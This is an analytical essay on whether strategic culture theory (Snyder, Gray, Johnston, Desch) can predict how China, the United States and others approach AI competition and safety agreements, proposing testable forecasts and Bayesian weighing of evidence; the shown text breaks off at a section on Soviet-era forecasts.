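# Does strategic culture predict how nations approach AI competition?

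## Strategic culture and the explanations that compete with it

Strategic culture is a political community's lasting, shared beliefs about threats, the use of force and acceptable risk. The idea comes from the study of nuclear strategy in the 1970s. Analysts now use it to forecast how China, Russia, the United States and other countries will compete over artificial intelligence, and in particular whether a rival government will take the dangers of AI seriously. Many people make similar forecasts without using the term, reasoning from Confucian or Daoist ideas about technology or from a national taste for risk. Here, "cultural account" means any explanation or forecast that rests mainly on strategic culture or on national character more broadly.

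One such forecast holds that China's leaders will not fear losing control of AI, so they will give nothing up to prevent it. It circulated in September 2026, after American AI developers had warned that their systems might escape human control. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the journalist Lily Kuo contrasted Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with a response that Beijing might find simple: cut the power, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. A machine-written summary above the article also gave a cultural reason, that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature and not as a destructive force. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* argues more carefully that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers feel less alarm about AI than Western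 ones do. The forecast stretches this claim about philosophers to cover the government.

Whether that is right matters for AI policy. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears from people who work on AI: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion depends on the forecast that China won't slow down, and Thompson adds that the people who rely on it tend to begin by saying they are no experts on China. If they are wrong, the United States passes up an agreement it could have had, but if it wrongly assumes that China will slow down, it holds back while its rival does not. There is already some evidence against the simple version of the forecast. The Straits Times described Chinese policymakers working on some of the same risks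 in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned of a threat to human survival.

In these arguments, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot withdraw it. Loss of control is the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. A safety choice is a state's or developer's decision to test, limit, disclose, delay or regulate an AI system because of its dangers.

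### Snyder, Gray and Johnston

Jack Snyder coined the term "strategic culture" in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a report for RAND, an American defence research organisation. American strategists were then developing doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which both sides would hold back in their choice of targets and weapons. Snyder argued that these doctrines clashed with deep-rooted Soviet beliefs, and that Soviet leaders might therefore not observe the restraint that Americans expected. He was warning against what is now called mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival sees a situation and reasons about it as one's own side does.

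*Strategic Culture* (Kuznar, Heath and Popp, 2023), a review for the US Joint Staff, quotes Snyder's definition of the term, which covers the beliefs, learned emotional reactions and habits of behaviour that people in a "national strategic community" have in common because they picked them up from teachers or by copying others. That community is the people who make and study strategy, not the whole nation. Snyder also cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that deep beliefs can change slowly, and that in a crisis the temptations and constraints of the moment might independently affect decisions. The founding text therefore leaves room for non-cultural explanations.

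Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, developed the idea of strategic culture during the 1980s under the name "national style". Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, describes culture as the persisting ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and preferred methods that a security community forms through its particular history and passes on. He includes behaviour too, though he allows that it may be tidier to call the beliefs "culture" and the conduct "style". He sees culture as the setting of every decision rather than one cause among several. His best example is Britain in the First World War, when a maritime power with a maritime outlook sent a mass army to the continent. Gray writes that British strategic culture explains why that role felt so alien to the British, but not why Britain took it on.

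Gray openly concedes that scholars of strategic culture are better at interpreting what a rival's act means than at predicting the act, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants forecasts. In a 2006 essay, reprinted in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2026), he puts it more briefly: "culture need not dominate."

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, wanted a concept that evidence could count against, so in "Thinking about Strategic Culture" (1995) he took behaviour out of the definition. He defined strategic culture as a system of symbols (stock arguments, analogies, metaphors) that gives a community lasting preferences about military force and makes those preferences seem the only realistic ones. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023) reduces its core to three questions about how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum, so that one side's gain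 is the other's loss, and how well violence works. A community that answers "high" to all three is hyper-militarist, and one that answers "low" to all three is hyper-pacifist. The answers yield a ranking of options, which an analyst can look for in a community's texts before turning to what its leaders did. The ranking may show in analogies such as China's "century of humiliation" at foreign hands or in maxims such as "if you want peace prepare for war". Gray thought that separating culture from behaviour was as mistaken as a doctor treating body and mind as separate.

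Johnston's approach is the one to use for judging a forecast, because culture cannot predict conduct that is already part of its definition. Kuznar and colleagues narrow their own definition for the same reason, including only traditional, repeated behaviour. Johnston's three questions concern force between states and do not mention technology, and a belief that AI belongs to the natural order answers none of them. Some of the best-known cultural claims about AI therefore do not draw on strategic culture in the strict sense, and any success the concept has had in explaining military affairs does not automatically support them.

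### Whose culture?

Kuznar and colleagues find strategic cultures at the international, national and subnational levels, including in parties and single organisations. Gray extends the idea to armed services and the specialities within them. A submariner and a naval aviator in the same navy, for example, may think differently about war. Strategic culture also differs between generations. Kuznar and colleagues cite the political scientist Christopher Twomey, who judges that studies of organisational cultures within a state have been more consistent, and rest on better evidence, than studies of whole nations. This matters for AI because most public forecasts are about nations, where by his account the research is weaker.

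Johnston identifies elements of at least three strategic cultures in China. One is hyper-militarist and draws on Maoism, Leninism and ethnic stereotypes. Another is ordinary power politics, with some room for shared interests. A third is liberal and internationalist, and treats development as something that can benefit all sides. He advises analysts not to name cultures after countries, and to write instead that a country's current decision-makers hold a particular type of strategic culture.

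The community does not have to be a public body either. Jordan Schneider, the editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction American AI developers read when they were young has deeply influenced them, and that they believe they are building the future it described. He is describing the culture of a profession, which would be a poor guide to the Pentagon.

The main scholarly treatment of AI and strategic culture is Farrell and Payne's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, in the *Routledge Handbook of Strategic Culture*. They reason that because strategic culture operates at organisational, national and international levels, it can be expected to affect the military development and use of AI at all three. They see early signs of difference among the United States, Russia and China. They add that groups of states and scientific communities may,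 over time, come to share an understanding of which military uses are effective and appropriate. Military technology may also affect strategic culture, and Farrell and Payne open by asking how each affects the other.

The thesis that national cultures make countries behave differently while international ones make them behave alike is a sensible guide to where to look, but a loose basis for forecasts. It fits both divergence and convergence until someone specifies which level will prevail, on what issue and by when. It is also about armed forces, whereas most of the dispute over AI safety concerns civilian companies and the ministries that regulate them.

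### Encirclement and risk appetite

Two cultural ideas do most of the work in writing about AI competition.

An encirclement tradition is an inherited belief that hostile powers surround the country and mean to contain it. The causal chain starts with a history of invasion or humiliation. Schools, memorials and official speeches pass on a lesson from that history. Leaders who grew up with the lesson then read foreign actions through it, so that an export control or a proposal for a joint pause looks like one more attempt to keep the country down. Policy follows: self-reliance, haste, and suspicion of any limit that a foreigner proposes. Some of the links are easy to see in China. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* quotes a saying that Chinese schoolchildren learn, "Backwardness brings on beatings by others." And Beijing sees calls to slow AI development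 as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

The saying is a twentieth-century political slogan inspired by Stalin, so cultural analysts should be cautious about treating it as evidence of strategic culture. It is a shared belief, and perhaps by now a lasting one, but it is also one the Party chose to teach in schools.

The cultural explanation treats risk appetite, the amount of danger an actor accepts for a given gain, as a trait of whole nations. It holds that people who have seen technology bring rapid improvement expect more of it, and that their leaders either share this expectation or answer to a public that does. The state therefore accepts dangers that a more anxious country would refuse. The usual evidence is surveys. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85%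 of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

The gap is wide, but it supports only the first step of the argument. Asterisk itself offers another reading. Many Chinese people remember losing their jobs, or seeing others lose theirs, in the widespread layoffs of the 1990s. People who fear being left behind also rush to adopt new technology, so an outsider may mistake their fear for optimism. Liking a useful product also doesn't imply tolerating a small chance of catastrophe, and someone still has to show that public opinion influences the people who make decisions.

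In both chains, beliefs can fail to shape policy, and sometimes policy may shape beliefs instead. The Lowy Institute's *Real AI gap between China, West isn't chips or models* argues that national narratives matter for AI policy, and describes the Chinese narrative of "great rejuvenation" as legitimising the use of central state capacity that already exists. If so, the narrative helps leaders justify and carry out a policy rather than giving them the reason for it.

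### Four explanations that do without culture

**Bureaucratic politics.** Graham Allison gave the classic statement of this view in *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis. Agencies have different missions and budgets, so their officials see the same problem differently and bargain over what to do. The outcome depends on their rank, skill and control over the process, and it may be a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. For AI, this view predicts that a safety rule will reflect the priorities of whichever agency is responsible for it, and that policy will change when responsibility moves to another agency.

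This explanation is close to organisational culture, and the two are hard to separate. An air force that believes in bombers, for example, also gets money for them. Evidence from China is thin because the bargaining happens out of sight. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published his own essay in September 2026, while Beijing was rejecting American "fearmongering". The essay might reflect the ministry's own concerns or just a division of labour. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, expects Beijing to enter any negotiation with a more unified position than Washington's.

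**Market structure.** This explanation starts with the number, size, funding and inputs of the firms in an industry, which determine which strategies are profitable. Firms then decide what to release, how openly and after how much testing, and the government has to weigh the interests of the resulting industry. China's market is crowded, with nearly 1,000 large language models by a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that Chinese companies earn little at home from text models and general assistants, and that foreign demand now drives their growth. Companies in that position have a commercial reason to publish their weights, whatever their views about nature or humiliation, because foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can then run the models on their own servers.

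**Competitive position.** A state's approach to AI may depend on whether it is protecting a lead or catching up, and on what it lacks. These determine which options it has, which dangers it meets first and which rules would hold it back most. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American companies were debating. On that view, China is calm about such risks because its models aren't advanced enough to raise them, and the calm should fade as the models improve. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research body in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American developers' safety work.

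A country's position may even explain the ideas that cultural accounts start from. *Smart supremacy*, an essay reprinted in DT Next, argues that China and the United States are racing in different directions because they conceive of AI differently: Americans pursue superintelligence, while the Chinese want practical tools throughout society. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, observes a similar difference but argues that each country favors a vision of AI that suits the strengths it already has. China is short of chips and strong in robotics, so its researchers imagine AGI arriving slowly through machines that act in the physical world. Americans have plenty of chips and imagine a sudden takeoff in software. If Qian is right, an analyst who interviews Chinese researchers and forecasts policy from their distinctive philosophy of AI is indirectly basing the forecast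 on China's chip supply.

A competing explanation is **regime survival**. Rulers want to stay in power, so they regulate a technology according to whether it strengthens or weakens their hold. Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are core to what Beijing means by "AI safety". Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", censors remove articles that conflict with the state's aims, and company founders have learned from the treatment of others to avoid the large questions. The absence of public alarm is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese people believe.

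The forecast about pulling the plug belongs here more than under culture, because it rests on a state's confidence that it can shut AI down. Beijing could lose that confidence, and its calm, for practical reasons, for instance if it discovered that a dangerous open-weight model was already running on machines all over the world. A belief that AI is part of nature would presumably survive that discovery. The newspaper's summary presented the two reasons as if they were one.

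### One decision, six readings

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated approach to slowing frontier AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development (SCSP 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Every explanation above can easily account for China's side of this outcome.

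| Explanation | Why refuse to slow down? | Why agree to talk? |
|---|---|---|
| Encirclement tradition | A pause that Americans propose looks like containment | Talks reveal what the rival is planning |
| Risk appetite | The gains seem worth the danger | Talking delays nothing |
| Bureaucratic politics | The agencies that promote industry outweigh the cautious ones | Diplomats and security officials get a project of their own |
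| Market structure | Companies that live on foreign sales cannot hold models back | Foreign customers want reassurance |
| Competitive position | A pause would freeze China in second place | The follower learns from the leader's accidents |
| Regime survival | The Party needs the growth and trusts its own controls | An accident that caused disorder would threaten the Party too |

None of these readings is silly, and several could be true together. A leader can sincerely believe in encirclement, run a country that is behind and want to keep his job. But an analyst who holds any one of these readings will see the September summit as confirmation, and should not, because the summit also fits the others.

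Cultural readings have more difficulty explaining the American refusal. Donald Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position as well. An account that derives China's refusal from Chinese history can't explain the American one. It needs a second cultural account, perhaps about American faith in technology, that happens to lead to the same policy. Competitive position explains the two refusals a little better, since the leader wants to keep its lead and the follower wants to close the gap. But that explanation is also open to doubt, because it derives the same refusal from opposite positions and is therefore hard to disprove.

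The two explanations differ on what would make China more willing to accept limits. Suppose Chinese developers caught up with American ones and began to have frightening accidents of their own. Beijing should become more open to limits if it had refused them because of its competitive position, but it should remain as suspicious of an American proposal as before if it had refused because of a tradition of fearing encirclement.

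## Turning a cultural claim into a prediction that could fail

A forecast that Beijing will stay suspicious of American proposals even after Chinese AI has caught up is useful because events could contradict it. Most cultural claims about AI aren't stated in a way that events could contradict, and scholars disagree about whether they can be. Gray and Johnston debated this in the 1990s, and anyone who wants to forecast with strategic culture has to take a side.

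### Culture as context or as cause

Gray argues that everyone who makes strategy grew up in some community and learned its habits, so nothing they do can be free of culture, including the things their culture discourages. "Germans cannot help but be Germans," he writes, whether or not they are fighting the war they would have chosen. He calls culture a context, and he prefers that word's Latin sense of weaving together to its usual sense of surroundings. On this view, nobody can separate culture from everything else and ask which of them caused a decision.

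Johnston had excluded behaviour from his definition of strategic culture to avoid circular explanations, and he defended that choice in 1999. Suppose an analyst says that Russia conceals AI accidents because it has a secretive strategic culture, and the evidence for that culture is that Russia conceals accidents. The explanation only repeats what it was supposed to explain. If Russia then published a full account of an accident, the analyst could keep the explanation by redescribing the culture as secretive but pragmatic. Johnston also complained, in a passage that Gray quotes, that early writers had included technology, geography, ideology and past conduct in the concept, although each could be a separate explanation and might even conflict with the others.

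Gray and Johnston agree on more than their tone suggests. Gray admits that he and his colleagues may have been "perilously tautological" and probably pressed the cultural argument too hard because it was new. In his reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston writes that they both see strategic cultures as critical to explaining how groups think and act on the use of force, and not merely as reflections of the distribution of material power.

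*What is the context?* (Poore 2003) examines the weak point in Gray's position. Gray lists culture as only one of seventeen dimensions of strategy, alongside others such as technology, geography and time, yet he also holds that culture pervades everything strategists do. He allows that geography may stop a state from acting on its cultural preferences, which makes geography a cause in its own right. Johnston argued that once something other than culture can explain behaviour, the only way to learn which explanation is right is to test them against each other. Poore would instead repair Gray's position by accepting "context all the way down", the view that mountains and missiles mean nothing to strategists apart from the culture that interprets them. He concludes that looking for causal, falsifiable theories of strategic culture is futile and recommends detailed description of particular cases.

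Poore's version can't support a forecast, though it is consistent and may be a good account of what historians of strategy do. If culture is the context of every possible decision, no decision is evidence about it, and knowing the culture doesn't make any decision more likely than another. The question of whether to include behaviour therefore matters as much to forecasters as to theorists. Gray saw it more narrowly in the 2006 essay that the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) reprinted, where he called it a "burning issue for theory builders" and of no great significance otherwise.

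Gray's work is still a good source of hypotheses, some of which could be proved wrong. He expects security communities to do badly at tasks foreign to their traditions, and gives American special operations as an example. He also expects culture to show most strongly when leaders have to decide quickly and under pressure, because they have no time to study the case and must rely on what they already know. Snyder had warned of nearly the opposite, that in a crisis the temptations and constraints of the moment might outweigh culture. So strategic culture by itself doesn't predict how a government would behave in the first hours of an AI emergency. The forecaster also has to specify whether culture will matter more or less than usual at that point.

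Later scholars have not settled whether strategic culture causes behaviour. Kuznar and colleagues describe a 2005 workshop where about two dozen specialists could not agree on this, though they did agree that strategic cultures exist, that researchers can identify them systematically and that practical concerns such as military strength and alliances may override them. Kuznar and colleagues treat culture's influence as an open question, to be tested separately in each application. That seems right, and it means that the concept's general reputation is not evidence for a particular claim about AI.

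### Johnston's method and the Ming dynasty

Johnston set out his method for testing strategic culture in "Thinking about Strategic Culture" and applied it in *Cultural Realism*, his 1995 book on China. The researcher begins with texts from the period when a community formed the ideas about force that later generations inherited, and extracts from each text a ranking of strategic options, such as attack, defence and accommodation. If the rankings differ, the community has no single strategic culture, and the inquiry stops or splits. If they agree, the researcher looks for the same ranking in what later decision-makers wrote, and only then compares that ranking with what they did.

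Johnston studied the *Seven Military Classics*, a collection of older works on war that became a standard part of Chinese military education. He looked at how the texts linked causes to effects, such as what a ruler should expect from attacking, and at the symbols they used for enemies and for force. He found two rankings of strategies. The first, which he named Confucian-Mencian after the philosophers Confucius and Mencius, puts accommodation first and attack last, on the theory that a well-governed state wins its enemies over. The second puts attack first and accommodation last, based on the view that conflict is constant and the enemy is implacable. He named it parabellum, from the Latin for "prepare for war". It includes a rule of flexibility, under which a state attacks when it is strong and otherwise defends or makes terms until its strength returns.

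Johnston then examined what officials of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) advised about the Mongols to the north. The parabellum ranking dominated their advice. Policy also broadly followed the ranking, and the Ming were readier to attack in years when they were strong. The Confucian-Mencian language was mostly idealised talk, useful for justifying decisions. Johnston concluded that countries may differ less in strategic culture than people who use the concept tend to think.

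A forecaster who had read only Mencius would have expected the Ming to be accommodating, and would have been wrong, because officials don't necessarily act on the texts their civilisation most admires. The same problem applies to forecasts about AI. Anyone who predicts Beijing's attitude to loss of control from Daoist ideas about nature should first show that those ideas appear in the writings of people who make AI policy.

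The result is also awkward for cultural explanation, because realism predicts that a state will attack when strong and bargain when weak, whatever Chinese texts say. Realism is the family of international relations theories that explain what states do by the power they have and the threats they face. In Johnston's reading, power politics itself comes from ideas that people learn. A realist can answer that anyone living next to the Mongols would have learned the same lesson. Separating the two explanations would require a period in which the threat shrank but the old ranking survived, to see whether policy followed the threat or the ranking. According to Poore, Johnston came to doubt in a later study of Mao's China that material explanations can be tested against explanations from ideas at all, and turned to testing one set of ideas against another. Giving up the first kind of test would weaken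 forecasts about AI, where two of the main rivals to culture are material explanations, a shortage of chips and a crowded market.

Johnston warns analysts not to credit culture with a decision until they have compared it with rival causes. He argues that a strategic culture might exist and still not explain what a state does, because standard procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or the adversary's own moves can each keep it from shaping behavior. These caveats are sensible, but a forecaster whose prediction failed can use them as an excuse, saying that the culture existed but something blocked its effect. That excuse is fair only if the forecaster named the possible obstacle beforehand.

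### Desch's objection

Michael Desch, an American political scientist and a realist, made the best-known case against the cultural approach in "Culture Clash" (1998). He argued that cultural theorists tended to study cases where realism and culture predicted the same outcome, so a correct prediction didn't favour either theory. He wanted them to take on crucial tests, meaning hard cases where the two predictions diverge. He thought cultural theories seldom won those tests and could at best supplement realism. According to Farrell's summary in *Correspondence*, Desch also objected that cultural variables are hard to define and measure, that their users are reluctant to generalise from one case to another, and that some cultural theories have more in common with realism than with each other. Johnston's Ming study makes the last objection easy to understand.

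Desch accepted that culture might explain why a state is slow to adjust when its circumstances change, or why it persists in a policy that harms it. Culture might also decide a state's policy when circumstances leave several options open, which is probably the best argument for taking it seriously in AI. Governments don't know how dangerous frontier models will become or how long a lead will last, so strategic calculation alone gives them little guidance, and their beliefs can influence what they choose. But so can agencies that want a bigger mission and companies that want fewer rules, and a forecaster still has to show that culture, rather than these interests, shapes the choice.

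Replying to Desch in *Correspondence*, Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999) all dispute the view that culture can only supplement realism. Gray objects to comparing the two at all, because the people who make realist policies also have a culture. That is true, but it doesn't answer Desch. If leaders from very different cultures all arm themselves against a stronger neighbour, knowing that each of them has a culture doesn't help predict what they will do.

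Farrell proposes replacing crucial tests with another method. One familiar alternative in political science is process tracing, in which the researcher establishes who raised an idea, when they raised it, and whether leaders used it while the choice was still open or only afterwards, to defend the decision in public. A single well-documented decision can then provide more evidence than a dozen outcomes studied without such detail. Suppose the minutes of a private meeting showed Chinese leaders rejecting an AI agreement because of how foreign powers had treated China in the past, before anyone mentioned chips. That would be strong evidence for the encirclement tradition. The same words in a newspaper editorial would be weak evidence, because editorials are written to persuade the public. Such minutes rarely become available while a forecast still matters, and Beijing's may never become available.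 For most readers, the practical method is therefore to compare predictions with outcomes, which still requires cases where the predictions diverge, as Desch demands.

Gray noticed that Johnston criticized the Cold War writers for making claims nobody could test, while Desch praised the same writers for making clear predictions and then judged their work "largely discredited". Both may be right about different claims, because an author can make a clear prediction in one passage and offer an explanation that would fit any outcome in another.

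### A procedure for forecasts about AI

Johnston's method and Desch's demand combine into a procedure that requires no special training. It can be applied, for example, to the claim that China will refuse limits on frontier AI because its leaders fear encirclement.

1. **Name the carriers of the culture.** "China" is too vague. The carriers might be the members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, or the officers who buy AI for the armed forces, or the founders of AI companies. Kuznar and colleagues ask analysts to identify which groups influence the decision in question, and that matters here because the group that holds the belief most strongly may have no say over safety rules.

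2. **Fix the source texts before looking at the outcome.** Any long civilisation has written down many incompatible ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst can choose among five traditions, and that each has an even chance of containing something that fits whatever the government did. The chance that at least one of them fits is 31 in 32, or about 97%. An analyst who picks the text afterwards will nearly always find a cultural explanation, whether or not culture had any influence. For leaders in office today, internal Party speeches and training materials are a better choice than the classics, and the analyst should record the list with a date.

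3. **State what would count against the claim.** This should be an event that an outsider could recognise, with a deadline. "Beijing will remain wary" does not qualify. "Beijing will not sign a binding limit on training frontier models within two years of Chinese developers drawing level" does, provided the forecaster also says how to measure drawing level. The forecaster must also close the usual escape routes in advance. Johnston notes a common American stereotype of the Chinese as masters of deception. For an analyst who holds it, a refusal to sign confirms Chinese hostility and a signature confirms Chinese cunning, so no event counts against the claim.

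4. **Write down what each rival explanation predicts.** Each rival deserves its strongest version, preferably written by someone who believes it. Realists aren't the only rivals. Bureaucratic politics, market structure and regime survival each give reasons for refusing limits, and beating one of them leaves the others standing.

5. **Keep only the cases where the predictions differ.** This usually removes most of the evidence. The September 2026 summit goes, for instance, because every explanation accounts for a refusal to slow down combined with an agreement to talk. What remains may be two or three cases, and the forecaster's confidence should be correspondingly modest.

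The table applies the last steps to four common claims. The right-hand column lists evidence that people often cite for each claim, even though the rival explanation predicts it too.

| Cultural claim | What it predicts about AI | What a rival predicts | What fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encirclement:** leaders believe that hostile powers mean to contain the country | The drive for home-made chips begins before foreign controls and continues after they end. Suspicion of foreign safety proposals survives when the country takes the lead | *Competitive position:* the drive rises and falls with the threat to supply. A country that takes the lead judges proposals by their effect on that lead | New chip subsidies just after new export controls |
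| **High risk appetite:** the nation accepts more danger for a given gain | Officials tolerate unusual danger in unrelated technologies as well, and go on doing so in AI after catching up | *Competitive position:* officials tolerate danger where the country trails, and less of it as the gap closes | Quick release of new models by a country that is behind |
| **Desire for political control:** a lasting belief that the state should supervise ideas and public order | Secure governments supervise AI speech too, and so do elected governments that share the tradition | *Regime survival:* rulers supervise AI speech when it threatens their hold on power, whatever the local tradition | An autocracy that makes chatbots follow its official line |
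| **American technological optimism:** technology will solve the problems that technology creates | Officials answer AI dangers with better technology and avoid agreements, even in fields where America trails | *Competitive position:* officials avoid limits that would cost America a lead and seek them where a rival is ahead | A refusal to slow down while American companies lead |

Some of these predictions depend on events that have not happened, such as China taking a clear lead in frontier models. But China may already lead in some narrower field of AI or robotics, and analysts can run a smaller version of the same test by studying its conduct there. The claim about risk appetite is even easier to test, because governments have long regulated dangerous technologies. China suspended approvals for new nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, which seems inconsistent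 with an unusual appetite for risk. It also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before the United States did. The nuclear decision is stronger evidence of how much risk officials were willing to accept, because it had drawbacks for China's own industry, while a government has less to lose by grounding a foreign rival's aircraft.

Stating a rival explanation helps test the claim about political control. People often attribute Chinese censorship of AI to Confucian respect for authority, but it could also come from the ruler's fear of losing power. Taiwan offers a useful comparison because it shares much of the Confucian heritage and has an elected government. If the tradition explains the censorship, Taiwan's rules for AI speech should resemble Beijing's more than those of other democracies do. If fear of losing power explains it, they should not. One comparison can't decide the question,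 but it tests the claim better than more quotations from Confucius would.

Research on strategic culture gives some support to the idea of American technological optimism. Gray describes a "machine-mindedness" in the American way of war that inclines Americans to seek a technological peace where they need a political one. Gray's claim is about armed forces, and officials who regulate civilian AI may or may not share this outlook. An analyst would have to name those officials as carriers of this culture before citing Gray for support.

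### How much should a piece of evidence count?

Even where predictions differ, they seldom differ completely. The likelihood ratio measures the difference: it is how probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation, divided by how probable it is under a rival. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't favour either. The rule for using it, which follows from Bayes' theorem in probability theory, is short:

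new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds convert to a probability when one divides them by one plus themselves. Even odds are 1, which gives 1/2, or 50%.

Suppose an analyst asks whether an encirclement tradition drives China's effort to make its own chips, or whether ordinary supply risk is enough to explain it. The analyst starts with even odds. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

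The most commonly cited evidence is that the effort followed American export controls. If the encirclement explanation is right, this timing is very likely, say 0.9. If the motive was ordinary supply risk, the probability might be 0.85, since any government that had just lost access to a vital import would probably look for a replacement. The ratio of the two is 1.06, which raises the analyst's confidence in encirclement from 50% to 51%. The timing is almost worthless as evidence for the cultural account, even though it is exactly what that account predicts.

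Now suppose the analyst learns that the drive began before the controls and continued after they were removed. If the encirclement explanation is right, this is fairly likely, say 0.7, because the fear doesn't depend on any particular control. If the supply-risk explanation is right, it is much less likely, say 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so an analyst who started at even odds would now give encirclement a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 78%. A later section covers China's actual record, and this is the kind of fact to look for there.

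A test of this sort can also fail, and the same numbers give the size of the loss.

| Illustrative evidence | If encirclement | If supply risk | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drive follows the controls | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| No drive follows the controls | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 40% |
| The drive predates the controls and outlasts them | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78% |
| The drive does not do both | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 27% |

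The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who first gave encirclement a 20% chance would begin with odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the same ratio of 3.5 gives a probability of about 47%, so that person would still think encirclement slightly less likely than not.

Weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Ten independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together move even odds to about 64%. But ten speeches that repeat the same slogan may all follow one instruction from the Party, in which case the analyst should count them once. Much writing on national character overcounts in this way, because a long list of examples feels like a strong case even when the examples share a single origin.

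The odds between the two explanations are meaningful only if the explanations exclude each other. A government can both fear encirclement and have a supply problem, so the analyst should compare "supply risk alone" with "supply risk and an encirclement tradition that adds to it". The percentages assume that one of these two explanations is right, so the 78% would be misleading if industrial ambition explained the drive better than either.

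The example's 0.2 probability of an early and lasting drive without encirclement may be too low. A government might want a chip industry for its profits and jobs, with no embargo in sight. Japan built up its own with state help in the 1970s. If such cases are common, the probability should be higher. Raising it to 0.5 cuts the ratio to 1.4 and the result to 58%. Two analysts who disagree about Chinese culture may actually disagree about this number, and they can start to settle it by looking at what other countries did when nobody was threatening their chip supply.

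## Checking the record of cultural forecasts about the Soviet Union

After the Cold War, forecasters had a rare chance to ask a rival's officials what they had really believed. In the early 1990s, retired Soviet generals, missile designers and Party officials talked to an American researcher about decisions that American experts had spent years explaining through Russian history and Soviet doctrine.

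### Two forecasts from 1977

American planners in the 1970s wanted the option of hitting a few targets with nuclear weapons, then pausing to bargain while most cities still stood. If Snyder was right about Soviet beliefs, a president who fired a few missiles as a signal might get a much larger attack in reply. Snyder wrote only that Soviet leaders "may not" show the restraint Americans expected, which was honest but made his forecast hard to refute.

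Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, was bolder. In "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", published in *Commentary* in July 1977, he argued that Americans came from a commercial society that saw war as an aberration, while the Soviet elite came largely from a peasantry that had learned to survive by cunning and coercion. He added that a country that had lost tens of millions of people since 1914 would have its own idea of unacceptable losses. He concluded that Soviet leaders didn't regard nuclear war as mutual suicide. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes a later book in which Pipes described their belief that the better prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society". According to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977), he told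 a dinner audience that October that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

Pipes had more influence than most historians. In 1976 he led "Team B", a group of outside experts whom the director of the CIA asked to write a rival estimate of Soviet strategy. The team acknowledged in the introduction to its report that its members had a reputation for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the CIA did. They concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won.

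### The interviews and their limits

The researcher was John Hines, a former American army officer who had retrained as a Soviet specialist and worked on Soviet strategy in Washington. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) reported the results to the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, and Hines (1995) covered the same material in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. The thesis prints interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven from the American. The Soviet group included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, and Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Party department that oversaw the defence industry. The American group included two former secretaries of defense, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger.

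Hines asked each person the same questions where he could, tried to interview them alone, and returned to many of them over several years. He also checked their answers against lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied down while studying there between 1973 and 1975. The lectures are a useful check because the officers who gave them could not have been trying to protect their reputations with an American interviewer in 1993.

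There are still good reasons for caution about Hines's evidence. Almost all the relevant archives after 1963 were closed to him. None of his Soviet subjects had sat on the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, so his evidence of its members' beliefs is second-hand. About a third of the printed interview pages come from one man, General Andrian Danilevich. Hines had also taken a side in Washington's arguments during the 1980s, against colleagues who thought Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Pipes did at least comment on an earlier draft.

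### Did Soviet leaders expect to win?

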